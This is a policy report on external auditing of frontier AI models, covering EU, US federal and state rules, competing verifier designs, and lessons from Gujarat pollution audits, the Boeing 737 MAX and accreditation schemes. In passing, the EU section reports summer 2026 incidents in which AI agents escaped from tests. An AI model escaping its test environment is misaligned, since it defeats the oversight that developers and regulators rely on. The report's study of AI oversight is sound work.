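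The detailed rules came into force on 10 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, they cover how providers must give access, how the Commission selects experts and how it conducts proceedings that could lead to a fine. The law firm CMS described a draft under which the Commission could demand access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure a model runs on. Such access would allow a much deeper examination than the Illinois provision on "materials" clearly guarantees.

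Before August, the Commission relied on AI companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. In May, OpenAI offered it access to a cybersecurity model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement on access, as The Decoder reported in *The EU wants to regulate AI* (2026). The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information late that month. The requests included questions about independent external evaluation, safety, security and monitoring models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By mid-September, the Commission was also building its own secure environments for testing models.

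Some lawyers think the AI Act doesn't cover the incidents over the summer in which agents escaped from tests, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A court might reject that interpretation. Even if it is right, the rules don't apply during testing itself, when an outside examiner might prevent an escape. This is a serious gap if verification is supposed to come before other people bear the risk.

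In mid-October, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that the Commission had neither found a breach of the Act nor imposed a penalty. In early November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She described formal investigations as a possible next step. Her remarks suggest that the Commission was still some way from evaluating a model under Article 92.

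Virkkunen also said that the AI Act obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. This is more accurate for companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice, including OpenAI and Anthropic, than for providers in general. The European Commission treats the Code as a way to demonstrate compliance, including through external evaluations, and providers that don't sign can try to demonstrate it by other means.

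The Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions. A company may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the Code's process. It may also skip it if it searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator, but it must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception could matter a good deal because there are so few qualified teams. Its effect depends largely on what counts as qualified, and the AI Office has been consulting experts on that.

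### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
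2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

For the third layer, the quotations in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* include no minimum level of access for the auditor and no commitment to publish the auditor's findings. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" may also let a company count a specialist's tests of its monitoring as the external assessment, without a wider audit. WBOI noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that some signatories were already doing part of what they promised.

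Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements. Its signatories said only that it may make sense to put the steps into law "over time". Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told WBOI that the accord was meant to balance regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was skeptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents. The objection seems stronger for the external audit than for the internal controls. A company can improve its own monitoring without being forced to, but its promise to accept an outside audit matters most when it would rather avoid one.

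The promise became more specific on 3 December, when administration officials met the companies. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They made a weaker commitment on the board committee, which they "will aim to" have meet by that date to review compliance.

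The auditor is thus supposed to arrive up to a month before the standards. This may be useful if the auditor helps expose weak standards early, but an auditor that helps write the standards will later be judging partly its own work. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to set shared standards, which carries some legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A law that imposed the same audit on every developer would leave competitors less to negotiate.

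### What Congress could change

The accord is separate from the federal government's reviews of advanced models, which are also voluntary. In June 2026, Trump ordered officials to complete a framework for these reviews by 1 August. Officials met the deadline, but companies invited to a briefing had not seen the details beforehand, and the White House would not say whether it would publish them, as Semafor reported in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

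In October, Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which covers internal risk management, corporate governance and independent third-party evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring. A federal statute like this could extend an audit duty to the whole country or replace the state laws with something weaker. California's legislature anticipated this by providing that SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it. Trump had already signed an executive order on a national AI policy framework in December 2025, aimed at removing barriers to innovation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Presidential executive order on a national artificial intelligence policy framework*. But an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself.

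Illinois allows a developer to follow federal rules instead of the state's, but only if the federal rules require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own. The accord presumably wouldn't qualify, since it requires nothing. New York and California also accept equivalent federal rules, but only for reporting incidents.

### Duties, disclosures and promises

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it covers | Who examines | From when | If the company fails |
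|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the Act's framework and disclosure rules | Independent third party hired by the developer | 1 January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Disclosure of safety practices, risk assessments and use of outside evaluators | No outside examiner required | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
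| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Similar disclosures, in more detail | No outside examiner required | 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Providers of general-purpose models | Compliance with the Act, or systemic risk | AI Office or experts the Commission appoints | 2 August 2026 | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; in extreme cases, recall |
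| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Systemic risks of their models | Qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions | On signing; Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Harder to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Whether internal controls work | External auditor or evaluator | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 | No legal penalty |

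Only Illinois requires companies to be audited regularly. Article 92 requires them to submit to examination if the Commission asks for it, and the Code of Practice commits companies that sign it to outside testing. California and New York require disclosure, while the accord is only a promise.

State disclosure laws can nevertheless make some promises enforceable. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a developer that writes an annual outside audit into its California framework would violate the law by skipping the audit. It could still drop the commitment by publishing a revised framework and a justification within 30 days. The accord may also gain some legal force this way. California's attorney general could sue a signatory that falsely claims an auditor has approved its controls against catastrophic risk, though never hiring an auditor would not by itself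 break any law.

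## Should the verifier be private or public, and does it matter who pays?

Lawmakers already disagree about who should examine frontier AI. Illinois will require each developer to hire a private auditor, the European Commission can send in its own experts, and the White House accord leaves the choice to the companies. Other proposals would give the job to licensed auditors, a standards board or an international body. Much of the argument is about whether to trust an auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits.

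### Five candidates

Developers have the best claim to be the verifier on skill and access. They can test a model while it is still training, before outsiders know it exists, and stop the run the same day if they dislike the result. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023, updated 2026) don't want to leave verification to developers, but they call the companies' own adversarial testing an ideal example of the technology that regulation needs. They also describe the theory behind self-policing, which is that government should "harness the expertise and cost-minimizing incentives of industry itself" to reach goals that politicians set. Under this approach, an outside check only has to confirm that the company's controls work, which is roughly what the accord calls for.

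Developers have a conflict of interest when they verify their own systems. Brundage and colleagues say that letting companies assess themselves has a checkered record in other industries. Hadfield and Clark point out that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, long favoured leaving AI regulation to industry but by 2024 was calling for a market in AI testing companies.

Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Clark, who works at Anthropic, would create such a market by law. A government would set an outcome, license private regulators that could show they achieve it, and require every company in the field to buy the services of one. Companies could choose their regulator and switch. The licence would fix how much safety regulators must deliver, so they would compete on cost and efficiency instead. A regulator that fell short could lose its licence. For example, to keep frontier models from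 helping terrorists make biological weapons, a government might appoint experts to license testing firms. The experts would ask whether a firm's methods justify high confidence that a model can withstand the best available attacks, and would keep raising the standard as attacks improved.

The case for this market rests on incentives. Companies spend billions on making AI more capable, and Hadfield and Clark doubt that anything except profit will draw comparable money and talent into controlling it. They don't expect government engineers to invent the necessary tools, because "this is just not what the public sector is good at."

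The British government took a different view in 2023, when it set up what is now the AI Security Institute. Hadfield and Clark quote its "conviction that governments have a key role to play in providing publicly accountable evaluations". A government institute doesn't need to win a developer's next contract. It can draw on what the security services know about weapons and cyberattacks, and it answers to ministers whom voters can remove. The United States has a counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But neither country requires developers to submit to testing, so both bodies depend on developers' cooperation.

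Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, worry more about the standards auditors use than about who performs the audit. They think that internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing", that outside auditors need credible standards, and that industry can't credibly write them. But a fixed public standard would soon be out of date. In less than a year, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's underlying model twice and added the ability to handle images. Developers may also see a standard's tests beforehand, which makes a good score less informative. Manheim and colleagues therefore want a permanent, independent board that keeps revising audit methods. The board would have auditors examine how a company builds a model as well as the finished model, partly because tampering with training data may leave no visible trace in the model itself.

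Hadfield and Clark would reply that experts alone can't settle such standards. When boilers kept exploding on riverboats in the nineteenth century, a private body, the Franklin Institute, issued safety standards in 1836. Everyone already agreed that boilers shouldn't explode, but how much risk of misuse to accept in return for a more useful model is a political choice. Hadfield and Clark also had to pay about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards from ISO, under a licence that forbade them to share the text. They object mainly to industry bodies, which Manheim and colleagues also distrust. But their objection suggests a sensible division of labour, in which the board writes the methods and somebody accountable to voters sets the acceptable level of risk.

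None of these bodies could inspect a developer in another country without that country's consent, which is the main argument for an international verifier. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release. They add that Chinese data law and American export controls could each keep foreign auditors out. The closest thing to an international verifier is an informal network of the European Commission and nine countries, not including China. In July 2025, every member except the United States joined an effort to evaluate AI agents together.

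Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments will agree on much more. They cite an attempt to harmonize the rules for medical devices, which began in 1992 and failed after twenty years. Under their scheme, each country would license the private regulators it trusted, and a developer could satisfy several governments by hiring one regulator that they had all licensed. This wouldn't require a treaty, but it wouldn't help if a developer's home government refused to let the regulator in.

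| Verifier | Skill | Access | Speed | Independence | Public authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with an outside check | Highest | Complete | Immediate | Weakest | None |
| Licensed private auditors | Good if the market attracts engineers | Whatever the law or contract secures | Fast if there are enough auditors | Doubtful if developers choose them | Comes from the licence |
| Government institute | Varies with its budget | Voluntary unless a law compels it | Depends on hiring and political priorities | From developers, but not from the government | Direct |
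| Standards board | Needs experts in method | None of its own | Faster than legislation | Depends on who appoints it | Only if a law adopts its standards |
| International body | Could pool several countries' experts | Needs each state's consent | Slowest to set up | From any single state | Comes from a treaty |

A standards board could work alongside any of the others. The harder choice is between private auditors and public testers, and the small number of frontier developers counts against the private market. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three developers may not be enough to sustain competition among private regulators, because each regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing some. *Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of regulatory markets, likewise supposes there might be many fewer regulators than AI companies. If three auditors shared the accord's six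 signatories equally, an auditor that lost one client would lose half its business.

Hadfield and Clark also argue that a government would find it easier to watch five or ten regulators than a thousand companies. That is a good argument for using private regulators to oversee AI in banking or hiring. But a government with only six developers to supervise saves little or no work by supervising their auditors instead.

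### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Certified auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat have competed for clients since 1996, when the state's High Court ordered highly polluting factories to have their emissions audited every year. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. The court added safeguards that would seem reasonable in an AI law. The state pollution board had to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

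These safeguards didn't work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that regulators, auditors and factories all considered the audits unreliable. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 for an audit. At that price, many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

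The researchers worked with the pollution board on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before. In the new system, they assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the factory. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, so that the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

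Near the end, the colleges also checked a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors under that system had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but 59% of the colleges' readings exceeded it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, where a factory looks compliant without attracting attention. The table gives the share of particulate readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

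| Who chose the auditor | Auditors' readings | Colleges' readings |
|---|---|---|
| The factory | 73% | 19% |
| The researchers, at random | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories that had not hired them. The improvement therefore came from the arrangement, not from recruiting more honest auditors. Some false reporting remained under the new system, as the table shows.

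The factories also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). The drop was mostly in water pollution and mostly at the dirtiest factories, while the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits how the pollution board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory was less than 50% over a limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. The size of the drop is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few extreme readings contribute a lot to it. When Duflo and colleagues capped those readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

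The experiment introduced the changes as a package, so its results can't isolate the effect of paying auditors from a central fund. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. If factories can still choose their auditors, an auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency, whoever pays the fee. A factory can also bribe its assigned auditor if nobody repeats the readings. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomized the bonus separately.

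They also cite evidence from credit ratings, a market closer to frontier AI in having only a few large sellers. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. This was not an experiment, but the result is consistent with the evidence from Gujarat.

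Gujarat's old audit system is a warning for regulatory markets because it also had licensed auditors, price competition and the threat of losing a licence. Hadfield and Clark would answer that government must measure what private regulators achieve and punish those that cheat. Gujarat's pollution board had the power to do this, but it thought the audits were useless and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Licensing seems to have done little to improve the audits until someone repeated the auditors' work.

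### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing had more influence over its examiners than Gujarat's factories had over theirs, because some of Boeing's examiners were its own employees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers, but it lets manufacturers' employees do some of that work on its behalf. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that Boeing employees did this work for the 737 MAX, and that the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts.

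The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed the following March, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Investigators found that MCAS, flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down without a pilot's command, contributed to both crashes.

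The transportation department's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. The inspector general also criticized the FAA's guidance on adding new technology to existing aircraft, but concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. An auditor who checked only for compliance with that process might therefore have found nothing wrong.

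A House committee put more of the blame on Boeing's conduct. Good Morning America quotes its finding that Boeing failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical and played down its novelty to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and additional pilot training. The committee's majority staff also blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (quoted in House Transportation Committee, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). FAA head Stephen Dickson denied that the certification system was broken but accepted that it could improve.

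In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without the pilot's input. The FAA must approve each employee who does delegated work, and the Act forbids supervisors to interfere with that work. In February 2021, the chair of the House Transportation Committee promised to push the FAA to implement the Act "without delay" (House Transportation Committee, 2021). The inspector general still doubted that the FAA could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing.

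### What carries over to AI

The 737 MAX case is most relevant to developers that police themselves. A developer that writes its own safety framework decides which capabilities count as dangerous, much as Boeing decided how to classify MCAS. If it classifies a new capability as routine, an auditor who relies on the framework may never examine it. The remedies in the 2020 Act would also suit AI, since staff who test a model for their employer need protection from managers who want to release it. But the FAA could keep a plane on the ground, and no American official has comparable power over frontier models under the state laws or the accord, so a developer that misleads its examiners has even less to fear than Boeing did.

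Gujarat's repeat checks are harder to copy for AI. An engineering college could take a second sample from the same chimney and compare the numbers. But if two teams test whether a model will help attack a computer network, and only one gets it to do so, the other may have been dishonest, careless or just less skilled. Tying pay to agreement between the teams could penalize the better one. A second team could still confirm that the auditor ran the tests it reported, on the version it named, and that those tests give similar results when repeated. This would catch the worst abuse in Gujarat, reporting measurements that nobody had taken.

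Random assignment also assumes that auditors are more or less interchangeable. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the experiment's first year. AI evaluators are fewer and more specialized. Apollo Research concentrates on deception and SecureBio on biological risks, so a lottery might assign biologists to test a filter against network attacks. A public body could instead pick a suitable team for each audit. Unlike a lottery, this would allow favouritism, but it would still prevent the developer from choosing a lenient auditor.

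An AI auditor that displeases a developer can lose access to future models as well as its fee. Brundage and colleagues point out that assessors need a developer's cooperation to see its next model, and may feel pressure to avoid findings that would endanger that cooperation. A nonprofit funded by donations faces the same pressure. Gujarat's factories could face closure for failing to submit an audit, but an AI company that dislikes its evaluators can usually stop inviting them. Paying auditors from a central fund would therefore do little to make them independent unless they also had a legal right of access.

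Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its pollution controls properly on the day. A developer could likewise tighten its filters for an audit and relax them afterwards. Unannounced tests through ordinary customer accounts would make this harder. Brundage and colleagues note that special treatment for testers would undermine any assessment of how a company monitors its users. But testers who pose as ordinary customers may have to break the company's terms of use, so they need legal protection.

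Honest reports changed the factories' behaviour because the pollution board could act on them. The fines in Illinois are small relative to a large developer's revenue, so better auditing may change developers' behaviour less, unless bad publicity or the loss of customers adds enough pressure.

### Who should pay, and who should choose?

Evaluation groups currently rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. Brundage and colleagues list several other possible sources of funding, including insurers, large business customers, a regulator's fund and an industry levy. They don't recommend any one of them, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

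They like the idea of insurers paying because an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. But an insurer cares only about the losses its policies cover, and the worst AI accidents could cause losses larger than any policy would cover. Large customers would probably pay for answers about their own exposure and leave out everyone else's, as the bank in the earlier example left out the hospital's.

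A levy seems the best fit for frontier AI because the companies that create the risk would pay for the audits but have no say in who does them. Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy could greatly expand the field. For example, a levy of 0.1% would raise $20 million a year from a company with $20 billion in revenue. The weak point would be the body that distributed the money, which could reward undemanding auditors or withhold funds from a troublesome one. Fixed fees and published reasons for each appointment would limit this.

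Who chooses the auditor probably matters more than who pays. A developer that pays into a fund but can still dismiss its auditor keeps most of its leverage. It has much less if it must pay a fixed fee to an auditor whom someone else has appointed. The Gujarat experiment did not compare these two arrangements, but its researchers' reasoning about auditors' reputations supports this view. The Illinois rules are weak on this point because they let the developer hire a different auditor the next year.

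Developers have a reasonable complaint about losing all say in who audits them. They must show an auditor valuable secrets, and an official with no stake in the company might appoint a team with poor security. They could fairly ask for the right to object to an auditor on grounds such as security or a conflict of interest, as long as the public body decided whether the objection was sound.

### Can public bodies do the work?

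All this assumes that a public body has people who can judge an audit. Hadfield and Clark note that many observers see hiring top engineers as a major obstacle for governments. They admit that regulatory markets would not remove this obstacle, because officials would still have to judge the private regulators.

Britain's experience suggests that money can overcome much of the public sector's difficulty in hiring. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that the AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. They estimated that METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. They thought that only a few hundred people in the world worked full-time on such evaluations, so the British government employed a large share of them. The American center had far fewer resources, although most of the leading developers are American.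 These figures don't measure skill, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that the public sector can't compete for specialists.

Governments can also lose interest. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed NIST, the federal standards agency, to develop guidance for evaluating and auditing AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Later that year, his administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST support an "AI evaluations ecosystem". A private auditor with several sources of income might have got through those changes more easily than a government office. National institutes also tend to specialize in risks that match their government's priorities, according to Brundage and colleagues, which could leave other risks unexamined.

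Industry can influence public testers too. Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how pilots react when MCAS fails. The FAA was recertifying the plane at the time and had good reason to be wary. Hadfield and Clark list subtler sources of influence, such as lobbying, shared professional networks and regulators' dependence on companies for information.

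But replacing public testers with private ones doesn't remove the problem, because an AI company can then try to influence both the auditor and the officials who supervise the auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were protected from liability for their mistakes and had no formal government oversight. Hadfield and Clark treat them, along with Boeing, as a warning of what happens when governments rely on others without supervising them. They do see one advantage in having several private regulators, because competitors have an incentive to expose each other's cheating. A public institute and a private auditor that examined the same developer could check each other in a similar way, without a large market.

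Even a small public staff could do this by repeating some of the private auditors' work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. If six large developers each had one audit a year, repeating 20% of the audits would mean rechecking about one a year and leave the other five unchecked. The institute would do better to repeat part of every audit, choosing which part after the auditor had reported so that nobody could prepare for it.

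## How are auditors accredited, and who checks them?

Accreditation should keep careless auditors out, whereas a public institute that repeats part of an audit can catch them only once the audit is over. Other industries have accredited auditors for decades, but AI auditors were only founding a professional association in 2023. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) described the field as a "wild west" with a handful of reputable firms. In September 2026, California became the first American state to regulate who may audit AI, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

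### Accreditation in other industries

ISO and the IEC publish standards for organizations that test, inspect or certify things. For example, ISO/IEC 17025 applies to laboratories, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to firms that certify management systems, the policies and procedures an organization uses to run some part of its work. ISO/IEC 17011 applies to the accreditation bodies that assess these laboratories and firms.

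A firm that wants to certify how well companies manage information security applies to an accreditation body, which reviews the firm's procedures, staff qualifications and financial ties. Assessors then watch the firm's auditors work at a client. People who took no part in the assessment decide whether to approve the firm. The approval has a limited scope, so the firm can't use it to certify food safety, for example. Assessors come back at least every two years, and the accreditation body can narrow, suspend or withdraw its approval.

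Watching auditors at work can reveal problems that their written procedures don't, such as an auditor accepting every answer a manager gives. But auditors presumably take more care while someone is watching.

The EU has a similar chain for products that need outside approval before sale. Each member state names an authority that assesses certifiers and notifies the European Commission of those it approves, which are then called "notified bodies". The Commission and other member states can object. The authority must monitor these bodies and can restrict, suspend or withdraw their status. Under the AI Act, notified bodies examine some high-risk uses of AI, such as certain biometric systems and AI in medical devices. They don't approve general-purpose models, so this chain doesn't cover the evaluators who test frontier models under the EU's Code of Practice.

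### What an AI management certificate shows

In 2023, ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. An organization that follows it must assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, keep records, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the firms that certify compliance, including what their auditors must know about AI.

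Anthropic, a frontier developer, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman, an American assessment firm. ANAB, a subsidiary of ANSI, had accredited Schellman, and accreditation bodies from other countries periodically evaluate ANAB.

Such a certificate is evidence about the company but provides little evidence of how its models behave. To certify the developer in the network example, an auditor would check that it had a procedure for assessing misuse, that somebody was in charge of it and that staff had followed it, but wouldn't have to try breaking into a network. A developer could follow its procedure exactly and still record the wrong answer because its tests were weak. ISO/IEC 42001 also sets no limit on what a model may be able to do.

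Cybersecurity has had certificates for longer, and some have been badly misleading about whether a company was secure. Lawfare's *Enforcement of Cybersecurity Regulations* says that a unit of Ernst & Young audited the credit bureau Equifax every year from 2011 and certified that it met information security standards. In 2017, hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from Equifax. Twitter's outside assessors found its security sufficient while it was suffering a major breach. These two conspicuous failures don't show how often certification fails, and certification may have prevented other breaches.

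Laboratory accreditation is a closer precedent for testing what an AI model does. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to use methods it can show are valid and to compare its results with those of other laboratories. A laboratory that measures heavy metals in toys can do this, but there is no agreed method for measuring how much an AI model would help an attacker. An accreditation body would therefore have little to assess a testing team against.

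Some providers now combine the two kinds of check. In *Schellman CEO*, Schellman's chief executive, Desai (2026), describes a joint offering from AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and the company AIUC. The offering adds quarterly technical tests of AI agents to an examination of a company's controls.

### California's designated auditors

SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates the independent verification organization (IVO). The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an IVO as an AI auditor that California's Government Operations Agency has designated as having "demonstrated expertise" in assessing the risks of an AI system or model and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so.

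The law gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, designation criteria and suspension procedures. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moved that deadline to 1 May 2027. Neither document sets a date for designating the first IVO.

An applicant must show its qualifications, address the agency's criteria and supply documents that let the agency verify its claims. It must also name the benchmarks, technologies and methods it proposes to use. Letting applicants propose their own methods should keep the law from going out of date, but the agency will need staff who can judge whether those methods are good.

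The agency must consider at least four criteria:

- whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system in operation and identify suitable methods
- whether it has staff with enough technical expertise
- whether it identifies and manages conflicts of interest
- whether it is independent, with no operational or management dependence on the company it assesses.

An IVO may accept payment from the company it audits at "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but the IVO still faces the pressure to be lenient that Gujarat's auditors faced. A market rate may also be hard to identify when there are few buyers and sellers.

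The suspension procedures must take account of failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. They must also cover any conduct that reasonably casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. This last ground could include a badly done audit, but the agency would have to learn of it first.

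The agency won't learn much about an IVO's audits from its annual report. Starting no sooner than a year after designation, each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a summary of its standards and methods, and any relevant changes to its governance, its funding or the information in its application. It doesn't have to list the companies it assessed or what it found. SB 813 also doesn't require the agency to watch IVOs at work or inspect their finished audits, though the agency might be able to write such checks into its criteria.

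No developer has to use an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. Developers may still want an audit because it can count as evidence if someone sues them.

Earlier versions of the bill would have created a stronger system. In one, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private bodies for renewable three-year terms, and those bodies could have withdrawn a model's safety certificate. The version legislators considered in July 2026 would have created a seven-member commission to set standards. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise. The final law has no commission and no fixed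 term for IVOs. Instead, the agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology best, but they will help decide who may examine their employers.

### The auditor registry

AB 1405, signed the same day, applies to a wider group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit is one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for its AI to comply with state law. Newsom's order requires the registry to open by 1 December 2027, but doesn't mention the ban on unregistered audits, which presumably still starts in 2029.

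To register under AB 1405, an auditor pays an annual fee, lists its certifications and the California laws it audits under, and submits a standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor applies and give the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes this information but does not have to assess the auditor's skill first, so registration is much weaker evidence of competence than accreditation. The registry must carry a notice that the state does not endorse the listed auditors.

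Registered auditors must follow detailed rules on independence. They may not audit their own work, or take on a company if their ties to it would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. They may not assign anyone to an audit who, as an employee of the company, was materially involved in the subject of the audit within the past 12 months. Individuals may not negotiate for a job with the company while auditing it. An earlier version of the bill also barred them from taking a job there for a year after the audit, but the legislature dropped that rule, so an auditor can still hope that a favourable report will lead to a job offer.

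The auditor's report must describe anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in evidence or access. For example, an auditor who wanted to test a model without its filter but could not would have to disclose this if it left a material gap. The auditor must keep its supporting documents for ten years. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who do so. After giving notice and a chance to fix the problem, the agency can remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

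Accountants who follow their own profession's standards count as meeting AB 1405's rules on independence. They also count as meeting its rules on reports if their reports cover the required subjects. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints that accountants have broken the law, so the state doesn't have to build a second disciplinary system. However, an accountancy licence is evidence of skill in auditing, not of knowledge about AI.

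Mondaq describes the two laws as a two-tier system, in which the first tier is compulsory registration and the second is voluntary IVO designation. The table compares both with ordinary accreditation.

| Step | Accreditation under ISO standards | IVO designation | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing competence first | Required | Agency judges the application | Not required |
| Limiting the scope | Approval names the kinds of work | Not specified | Auditor lists the laws it audits under |
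| Watching auditors at work | Required | Not specified | Not specified |
| Following up | Visits at least every two years | Annual report | Annual fee and updates |
| Removing bad auditors | Suspension or withdrawal | Agency must write procedures | Removal after notice |
| Needed to do the work | Depends on the industry | No | Yes, for covered audits from 2029 |

SB 813's tiers are not fully consistent. The bill defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits, but it lets IVOs register without auditing legal compliance. A team that only tests for biological risks could perhaps become an IVO without ever doing a covered audit.

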